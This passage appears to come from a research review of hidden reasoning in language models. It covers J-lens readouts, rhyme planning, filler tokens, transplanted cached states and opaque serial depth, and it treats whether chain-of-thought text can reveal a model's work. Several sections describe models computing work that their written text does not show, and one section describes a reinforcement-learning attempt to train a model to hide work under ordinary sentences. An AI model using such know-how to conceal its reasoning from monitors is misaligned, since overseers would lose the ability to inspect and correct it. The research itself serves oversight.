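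The line-breaking task suggests that a model can compute and use an intermediate result that has no word-like form. This could still count as a reasoning step, because the definition doesn't require the result to correspond to a word. But the swap experiment doesn't establish such a step on its own, because it didn't identify the representation that controlled the line breaks. The addition of 4 and 17 also seemed to happen outside the J-space, although its result, 21, appeared there.

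Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a case that looks less like a routine habit. They studied how models respond to answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. A model could often tell that a suggested answer was wrong when asked to check it, but adopt that answer when solving the problem. In one group of logic problems, models adopted between 93 and 100 per cent of the answers they had correctly rejected.

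Kawada and Kellis found that none of the internal state controlling this decision in a Llama model was in the J-space, and they reproduced the separation in Qwen. The J-space could contain the judgement the model would express, while a different part of the activation determined what the model did. In that case, a word such as "wrong" read from the J-space would give a misleading account of the decision.

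Relationships between concepts may also be stored outside the J-space. A thought about a model deceiving its user involves the same concepts as one about a user deceiving the model, and a J-lens readout lists concepts without showing who does what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space contains that information in a less obvious form, using sentences in which the same person could either perform or receive an action.

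Dawlah and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover these roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream in all three models they tested. A probe that read only the J-space did worse than one that read a random subspace of the same size. Removing the J-space damaged Gemma 3 27B's ability to track roles but caused no specific damage in the other two models. Pushing activations along a role direction could still change which person a model named. The researchers conclude that the J-space can influence what a model reports about roles without containing the representation the model uses to assign them.

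A hidden argument about who did what may therefore depend on information that the J-lens can't show.

### Replications and technical doubts

Nanda was persuaded that models have a working memory for at least some intermediate results, and he regards the J-space as an imperfect approximation of it. He and two junior colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the core claims as replicated, but the results were mixed.

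In the replication on Qwen, the middle layers formed a less distinct band than in Sonnet 4.5, with two or three overlapping parts. Tests with multilingual prompts and spelling mistakes worked, but the arithmetic and poetry tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate result. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris whose representations are closely related. His explanation is plausible, but the tests most relevant to chains of hidden steps still lack a clear replication on Qwen.

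The J-lens also performs poorly on GPT-2. On the small and medium versions, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, it was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at 33 of 34 layers, and it was also worse at anticipating tokens further ahead. These tests didn't measure how well it finds intermediate results, which it is supposed to do better than the logit lens. In Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens also predicts the next token more accurately at most layers, while the J-lens is better at finding intermediate results. The GPT-2 results are therefore weak evidence against a working memory, but they are a reason not to assume the J-lens works on every model.

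Some of the apparent structure may come from the J-lens itself, which can only find directions associated with tokens. Its readouts will therefore look word-like whatever else the model represents. Yan and colleagues found that it favours tokens the model is likely to write soon and concepts that appear in relatively few contexts. They got better readouts by using only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects, which suggests that averaging over every position adds noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes a related problem, that a Jacobian is valid only close to one activation.

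The J-lens's restriction to single tokens is easier to address. Sonnet 4.5 splits "photosynthesis" into several tokens, so the J-lens shows only the fragment "phot". The Anthropic researchers built a template lens that could read the whole word by collecting passages that lead up to a particular word and averaging the model's activations just before it. Using this lens to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" also changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens couldn't do. Some results that seem to be outside the J-space may therefore belong to the same working memory but lack a single-token name. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer before the model has computed it.

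### The comparison with a global workspace

The Anthropic researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace described in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. The J-space also has a small capacity, and many operations can use its contents.

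The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the two systems work. The theory relies on loops that send information back and forth between brain regions, while a transformer passes information up its layers only once per token. *Verbalizable Representations* also provides no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. Nanda doesn't take a strong position on the comparison. He says it led to some useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into similarities found afterwards. The experiments don't settle whether language models are conscious, and the Anthropic researchers take no position on subjective experience.

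Human working memory fades within seconds unless a person keeps its contents active. A transformer's later layers, by contrast, can use attention to retrieve results from much earlier in the text, even though the J-space can hold only a few unrelated concepts at one position.

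## Work carried forward while the text says something else

Most of the hidden steps described so far took place in the forward pass that produced the answer. Longer hidden reasoning would begin at one token and continue at later ones while the model writes about something else. This requires something besides the text to carry over from token to token.

### Deleting the cached states

A model's cached keys and values can be recomputed from the text, which seems to rule out carrying forward work that the text doesn't show. Suppose a model has read a question and written half a page. If the program deletes every cached key and value and runs the same text through the model again, every layer gets the same inputs and does the same calculations. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the model produces the same keys and values, and therefore the same probabilities for the next token. Randomness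 doesn't change this, because it enters only when the program samples a token, and that token then becomes part of the text.

Nothing is lost, so the cache holds no information beyond the text and the model's weights:

cache = F(text, weights)

Cached states also carry work forward, even though a second run can rebuild them from the text, because that run has to repeat all the hidden work of the first. Similarly, a note of the product of 347 and 286 adds no information to the two numbers, but it saves multiplying them again. If the model has identified a spider by the end of a question, higher layers at later tokens can use that result without recomputing it, even though the word "spider" appears nowhere in the text.

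The same argument would make written reasoning look useless. If the program always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the entire chain of thought, so the program could delete the chain and regenerate it word for word from the prompt. The written steps may still have been essential to the answer.

The thought experiment does rule out a private memory independent of the text. If a user asks a model to think of a secret number, the model can't have chosen 4 in one run and 7 in another when the text is identical in both.

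The text normally determines the cache, so researchers can't tell from ordinary runs whether a later token depends on the text or the cache. They have to change the hidden state at an earlier position while keeping the text the same.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it, so it helps a model to work ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". Their attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" before the rhyming word.

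The researchers then suppressed both planned words and injected a feature for "green", trying one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline, several tokens earlier. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, considers this the sharpest evidence that the model plans. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their simplified copy of the model missed some plans, or the model doesn't always make one.

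*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports another example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. But the researchers made the swap at every token position, so this experiment doesn't show that the model stored the plan at the start of the line and read it later.

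*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two parts of such behaviour. In forward planning, a model represents the target rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. The change from "coming" to "morning" is an example of backward planning.

A change of plan can reach the rhyme through the cached states or by changing the words in between, which then suggest a different rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this on Qwen3, a family of open models, by altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line and letting the model write the second. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the rhyme changed to the injected one. A second test repeated the alteration but supplied the words in between that the model had written without it. The injected rhyme was just as likely. Those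 words couldn't have conveyed the new plan, so it must have passed through the cached states.

The same result suggests that the Qwen3 models do little backward planning, because words written for the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme more likely. Those words may still have had some effect. When the researchers supplied them without altering the features, the model returned to its original rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent after the original words.

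Small models may not plan at all, though the evidence conflicts. *What's the plan?* reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the hidden states at different positions. In larger models, the probes did better at the newline than at later positions in the second line, which are closer to the rhyme, but the advantage was clear only in the largest model in each of the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

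Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a rhyme word there, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. He also replaced the entire state at the newline, in every layer, with the state from an almost identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone.

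That test would have moved any plan stored at the newline, whatever its form, but it would have missed one stored elsewhere, such as at the last word of the earlier line, where the probes in *Where's the Plan?* also worked well. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on where the finding applies, not as evidence against planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Calculating while copying a sentence

*Verbalizable Representations* also describes hidden work that, unlike a rhyme plan, has nothing to do with the text the model is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. They applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly".

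From lower to higher layers, the readout changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. The two numbers appeared in the order the calculation requires, although neither was in the text.

When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first at the same token across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. In another version, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout included "forty" and nearby numbers.

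The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. When the researchers told the model to think about the concept, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. It also sometimes appeared when they told the model to ignore it. Mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so "orange" may be partly a response to the word "citrus". The numbers nine and seven are harder to explain this way, because the prompt never mentioned them.

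These experiments show that a reader can't tell from the copied sentence what else the model is computing. They are weaker evidence that the work continues from token to token, because the whole sequence from "arithmetic" to "seven" appeared at a single position. The model might repeat the calculation at each copied word. The evidence is also only a readout, so it doesn't show that the model used the nine to get the seven.

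### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens allow a more direct test. Researchers put the same string, such as a row of dots, between each question and its answer, so the string contains no information about any particular problem. If it still improves the answers, the improvement must come from how the model processes the extra tokens.

Early tests mostly found no improvement from filler. In 2023, Sachan and, separately, Lanham and colleagues tested commercial models on ordinary question-answering and maths problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. But Sachan found that GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not on others.

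Pfau and colleagues suspected that the models or the problems were at fault, and that transformers in general could make use of filler. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of items made up of digits, and the model has to say whether any three items add up to zero in every digit when it ignores the tens. One short list is

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

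The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in the first digit and 10 in the second.

This list has six pairs, and a model can use one dot for each. In one layer, the dot for C and D attends to both items and adds them to get 35. In the next layer, the same dot attends to B, which is 75, because adding it brings both digits to zero. The dots for the other pairs do the same at the same time. The final token then attends to all the dots and answers yes if any of them has a match. A list of twelve items has 66 pairs, so it needs more dots but the same number of layers.

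With filler dots, the model solved the problem perfectly. Without them, its accuracy was low on the harder versions, even after five times as many training steps. But the model needed careful training to use the dots. Half of the training examples for this method had written sums for each pair in place of the dots, which showed the model how to divide the work. When later steps in the written examples depended on earlier ones, the model didn't learn to use the dots.

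In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a similar four-layer model and applied the logit lens at the dots. The first two layers mostly showed numbers from the problem. The dot began to appear in the third layer and was the top prediction in the last, where the second most likely token was often a number from the hidden steps. This suggests that the model was still computing those steps, but it had trained on both dots and written steps, so the numbers might partly reflect uncertainty about which format to use.

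### Why filler adds parallel work but no extra steps

The 3SUM model gains from filler because its pairs are independent. Filler would not help in the same way when each step depends on the result of the previous one, because the computation at every dot starts from the bottom layer.

In the earlier three-layer grid, a result from layer 3 can get back to layer 1 only through the next token. With filler, the next token is another dot regardless of what layer 3 computed. The dot's embedding is the same for every question, so it can't carry the result back to layer 1.

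Suppose the task is to start with 1 and keep doubling, and each doubling takes one layer. A column of three layers can compute 2, 4 and 8. A hundred dots give the model a hundred columns, but each can only get as far as 8, because none can start from the 8 that another column computed in layer 3. If the model writes "8" instead, that token's embedding brings the result back to layer 1, and the next column can compute 16, 32 and 64.

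The table counts the cells available to the three-layer model from the last token of the question onward.

| Before the answer | Cells in total | Longest chain of dependent cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| 100 dots | 303 | 3 |
| 100 tokens the model chooses and reads back | 303 | Up to 303 |

The same applies if the model writes the dots itself, as long as it would write the same dots for any question. If the number or type of symbols varied with the question, they would carry information, and the filler would become a crude form of written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues show that filler leaves a transformer in the same class of highly parallel computations, even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the length of the problem.

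The number of layers limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence, but filler can still improve answers to problems that require several such steps. The whole chain may fit within the model's layers, but the model may carry out one step unreliably. Extra positions could let it try that step in several ways or gather the step's inputs in earlier layers. A step that takes six layers at one position might take three when the model splits the work across several positions, leaving more layers for the rest of the chain.

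### Recent models with filler

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that newer models benefit from filler without special training. The models he tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). On questions that required three facts in a row, placing 300 counting tokens before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

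*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on synthetic maths problems. The models had to answer without writing any steps, either immediately or after a count from 1 to 100. Each prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the count for seven of the models.

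| Model | Five to seven nested operations | Product of two four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

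The largest gain was 30 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic. But the researchers couldn't insert the count into that model's response, and they warn that this may have biased which responses they could compare. The other gains are small compared with what the same models gain from written reasoning.

The choice of filler also matters. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some of the 16 other kinds of filler did. On a task that involved counting variables in code, every kind helped, and a list of animals helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. But putting a list of animals or colours before a multiplication reduced the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy almost to zero, partly because the model abandoned the short answer format.

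A gain from filler tokens doesn't prove that the model worked on the problem at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by preventing the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The gain remained for multiplication without solved examples, even though the filler positions couldn't have contained any work on the question. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens might help by changing positions or redistributing attention.

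### Reading and transplanting the states at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for question-specific work in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
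| Give the last letter of a two-hop answer | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

DeepSeek V3 improved from 54 to about 72 per cent on a simpler task, adding a given number to one fact. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the tasks, as we would expect if the model uses the filler to work on the question.

When DeepSeek V3 answered without filler, up to 15.8 per cent of the answer position's attention at layer 40 went directly to the question. With 100 dots as filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 per cent, while 18 per cent went to the dots. The dots attended to the question and to one another. The researchers call this a relay from the question to the filler to the answer.

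They then used the logit lens to look for the two facts in the addition task. For tungsten and carbon, the facts would be 74 and 6, and their sum 80. The first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had probably found both facts and failed to add them.

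To test whether the answer depended on these states, Brauer and colleagues copied cached keys and values from one question into another. The two questions added the same number to different facts. For example, one might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93. They replaced the cached states only at the dots and left the text unchanged.

After this transplant, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and it ranked first 13 per cent of the time. The model still had access to the states at the original question's tokens, which may explain why a complete switch was uncommon.

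A more precise version used pairs of questions that each involved two facts and shared one of them. Replacing the states at all the dots moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only those at the 12 positions where the differing fact was often readable moved it up by 65 places. Replacing those at the other 41 positions moved it up by only 12 places and never switched the answer. The dots therefore contain different results at different positions, and the answer depends on those results.

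In a normal run, the question and the dots determine the cached states, so a second run can restore them if they are deleted. The transplant creates the case the thought experiment left open, in which some of the cached states reflect a different question from the one in the text. The answer then shifts towards those states.

The equations are a useful test of the limit on dependent steps, because each result needs the one before it. In one example, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the question asks for 3da − 79. The calculation runs

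51 → 102 → 81 → 243 → 164

Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems. Logit lens readings suggest that the calculation used the same sequence of layers across more positions, rather than taking more steps in sequence. Without filler, the results appeared in order through the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared across the dots but in the same order by depth. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the token where the model wrote it. The researchers caution that this comparison is a visual average over one task and doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms.

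Transplants also changed the model's answers to the equations. When the researchers replaced the states at 100 dots, 34.7 per cent of all answers changed, but only 6.4 per cent of all answers became the other question's answer. Most of the changes therefore produced a different wrong answer. This shows that the model relies on the dots, but it is weaker evidence that the model can use a transplanted result in the rest of the calculation.

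Someone with access to the hidden states can recover much of this work without knowing the question. Brauer and colleagues combined logit lens readings from all the dots into a list of 50 likely tokens and asked a second language model what the first was reasoning about. The second model's top two guesses contained the intermediate results in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the task and the first model. On two-fact addition, the second model relied partly on clues such as the names of elements. When the researchers left only numbers in the list for DeepSeek V3, the success rate fell from 82 to 36 per cent. Intermediate results that don't correspond to a recognisable word or number would be harder to find.

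### Hiding work under ordinary sentences

Filler tokens are an easy case for hidden work because the model doesn't have to use them for anything else. Some filler comes from the model rather than the researchers. When Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, examples and told it not to reason in words, it wrote dots or counts in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 per cent to 39.2 per cent with 25 dots and to 45.8 per cent with 25 counting tokens.

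Meaningful text is a harder test, because the model has to produce the right words while working on something else. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on pairs of school maths questions, rewarding correct answers to the second question. To encourage the model to work on the second question while writing about the first, they used one reward that penalised text in the first explanation that was relevant to the second question, and another that penalised long explanations of the second.

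The model earned the rewards without hiding any work. Under the first reward, removing the text about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5 to 94.4 per cent, but replacing that text with a single random token restored the accuracy. The second answer therefore required some token in that position, but didn't depend on any hidden work done while the model wrote about the first question. Under the second reward, the model wrote more about the first question, which made the second explanation a smaller share of the total.

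## How much can be computed before a token must be written

Filler tokens can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps, but written reasoning can. The necessity claim, that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through text, rests on this difference. Korbak and colleagues made the argument in 2025, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers.
2. Some problems need more dependent steps than those layers can perform.
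3. Only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.
4. A model that solves such a problem must therefore write something that depends on its intermediate results.

An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for every token. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, runs all 26 of its layers whether it is completing a familiar proverb or a mathematical proof. Attention can only pass results upwards through the layers, so the model must write a token to bring a result from the top layer back to the lower ones. Other designs can remove both limits, but most current models don't use them.

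The conclusion is only that a model must write something, and a person may not be able to understand what it writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer could in principle hide a calculation inside ordinary-looking text, and expect that developers could train one to do so.

The premise about problems is the hardest to establish. The argument requires problems that no practical method can solve without a long series of steps. Showing that people need that many steps, as they do for many problems, is not enough.

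### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 3 and 4. The obvious method is to follow the ball, which moves from place 1 to 2, then to 5, 3 and 4. Each step needs the result of the one before, so n swaps take n steps. A model that used one layer for each swap would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps, unless it wrote down the ball's place along the way.

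A faster method is to group the swaps into pairs and work out where each pair would send a ball from every possible starting place. The pairs don't depend on one another, so a model could process them all at once at different token positions and then combine the results.

| Starting place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first two swaps alone | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After the last two swaps alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
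| After all four | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The first two swaps move a ball from place 1 to place 5, and the last two move a ball from place 5 to place 4. The bottom row combines the two rows above it in this way for every starting place.

Combining n swaps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so four swaps take two rounds, 1,000 take ten, and 262,144 take 18. A task that seems to need hundreds of thousands of steps might therefore fit into a few dozen layers. Training may never lead a model to this method, but the premise is about what the layers can do, and they can handle far more swaps than the obvious method suggests.

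### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory makes the premise more rigorous. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute anything that an idealised type of transformer can. A threshold circuit is a network of units, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. "Constant-depth" means the circuit can use more units for longer inputs, but not more layers. TC⁰ is the class of problems these circuits can solve when the number of units grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal later extended the result to transformers with more realistic arithmetic.

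Following a ball among five or more cups is probably outside TC⁰. It is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, where circuits can gain layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it. (With three or four cups, oddly, a constant-depth circuit is enough.)

If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the ball through every possible number of swaps. But if each round of combining takes one layer, 60 layers are enough for 2⁶⁰ swaps, which is more than a billion billion. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a model has to write anything down for a text of realistic length.

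Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeat many times. Nobody knows how to skip steps without the factors of N. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example, planning in a Markov decision process, where each action can have several possible outcomes. An ordinary step-by-step program can solve this problem in reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the input can't.

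Even for these problems, the premise holds only if the model's size is limited. With enough memory, a model could store the answer to every input of a given length in a table and look it up in very few steps. Such a table quickly becomes too large to store as inputs get longer, so formal versions of the argument restrict the size of the circuit.

Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that writing intermediate tokens removes the restriction on depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. It can write the value of one gate at a time and use those values to compute later gates. In the cups example, the model would write the ball's position after each swap. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

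Experiments also show that the number of layers matters for inputs of ordinary length. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which some multi-hop tasks required a minimum number of layers. In models with fewer layers, the hidden chain of steps stopped before reaching the answer.

### Opaque serial depth

To apply the argument to a particular model, researchers need to measure how long its hidden chains can be. The number of layers is only a rough measure, because an attention layer performs more sequential steps than a simple multiplication, and new designs may not have clear layers. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed counting basic operations instead.

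They treat the model as a circuit in which each operation takes at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a model is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

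The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the model's parameter count, which rules out giant tables of answers. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point in the computation that people can interpret and the next. These points are usually the written tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a non-linear function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel, adds the results in pairs over two rounds, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output unit does the same without the function, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

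Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is not practical. The researchers therefore take a circuit they know to be correct, the model's own computation, and use its depth as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 1B, their hand calculation gives

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. The second term is there because attention has to add up contributions from more positions in a longer text. Doubling the text adds only 8, so the depth of a pass is nearly, but not exactly, fixed. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the bound is 4,490, or about 170 operations per layer.

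They also wrote a program that does the calculation automatically. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the newer Gemma 4 models with texts of 256,000 tokens. The table gives the bounds for Gemma 3 at each model's maximum text length.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
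| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | | 21,235 |
| Gemma 4 31B | | 13,750 |

The program overestimates the depth of the Gemma 3 models by 27 to 29 per cent relative to the hand calculation, because it follows the code as written and misses ways to combine operations. This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Gemma 4 26B A4B also has a higher bound than the larger 31B model. This is surprising because the 26B model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward units for each token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had found signs that such models have lower depth. The gap may reflect a real difference in design or only how Google wrote the code.

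### What a bound of 21,235 means

The bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B counts additions and multiplications. A single reasoning step, such as getting from "spider" to 8, takes a great many of these in sequence, so the model can't take 21,235 reasoning steps in one pass. In the earlier example from Claude Opus 4.5, getting from 21 to 42 took about 8 per cent of the model's layers. If every step took that many layers, only about a dozen would fit in one pass. Other steps may take fewer, so this estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the number of reasoning steps in a pass is far below the bound.

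The bound depends only on the architecture, so a network with random weights has the same opaque serial depth as a trained model with the same architecture. It also doesn't measure how much a model can do in parallel.

The upper bound holds for every prompt. However much reasoning it writes, the Gemma model can't perform a chain of more than 21,235 of these operations without passing through a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain through the whole text might contain about 21 million operations, but tokens would interrupt it 1,000 times. The bound is useful for comparing designs, because removing those interruptions would multiply the length of the longest uninterrupted chain, whereas adding a few layers would increase it only slightly.

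A model's opaque serial depth depends on which points in its computation researchers mark as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at a point alone, and whether training pushed the contents of that point towards human language. Neither test gives a precise rule. If researchers decided that the model's written tokens were unreadable, its opaque serial depth would grow with every token.

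### A revised definition

In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a more specific rule. A written token counts as an interruption if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or computer code. It does not count if the developers added other kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or a new set of invented symbols, or trained the model to treat its words as a code for some other type of data.

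Ordinary training after that stage doesn't affect the count, even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. The researchers accept this weakness because their rule lets a developer work out the depth before training begins. A low depth means long reasoning has to pass through words, but someone still has to check whether those words make sense.

They also changed what counts as one operation. Any function of two 32-bit values now has a depth of 1, so a circuit can merge several steps that the earlier method counted separately. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations replaces the polynomial limit on size. For a standard transformer, the new measure, called NLS depth, is roughly

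L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in the vector at each position, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and vectors with 1,152 entries, so at 32,768 tokens the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful calculation gives 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. The model is the same, so figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

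According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Their count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro includes 12,200 operations that have little to do with reasoning. These come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a group of 16 numbers, twice in each of 61 layers. The procedure has no learned parameters and couldn't carry out dangerous reasoning, so the researchers consider its large contribution a flaw in their definition of NLS depth.

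In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If that continues and the computing power used for training keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. The depth of most commercial models is secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So growth in depth alone is unlikely to change the necessity argument quickly, provided developers keep to the standard design.

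### How models use their layers

Models may use much less depth than they have. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. In the second half, skipping a layer had little effect on the layers above it and almost none on later tokens, although it still affected the current token's prediction. The logit lens showed the model's predictions moving towards their final form from about the middle onwards. They concluded that the second half mostly refines a prediction and does not build new results on earlier ones.

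The weak effect on later tokens is partly expected from how attention works. In an 80-layer model, only layers 71 to 80 can use a result from layer 70, even at later tokens, so storing reusable results there would help little. The weak effect on higher layers is better evidence that the model doesn't use its full depth for a chain of steps.

If models used their depth this way, harder problems should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared maths problems of different difficulty and questions involving different numbers of facts, though they used only 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. The large model seems to spread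 similar work over more layers, so doubling a model's opaque serial depth might add little to the length of its hidden reasoning.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They estimated the layer at which each model stops building its answer and starts refining it. The relative depth of this layer was about the same in larger models, on harder tasks, and in versions trained to write long chains of thought. The better reasoning of those versions therefore seems to come from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation before each one.

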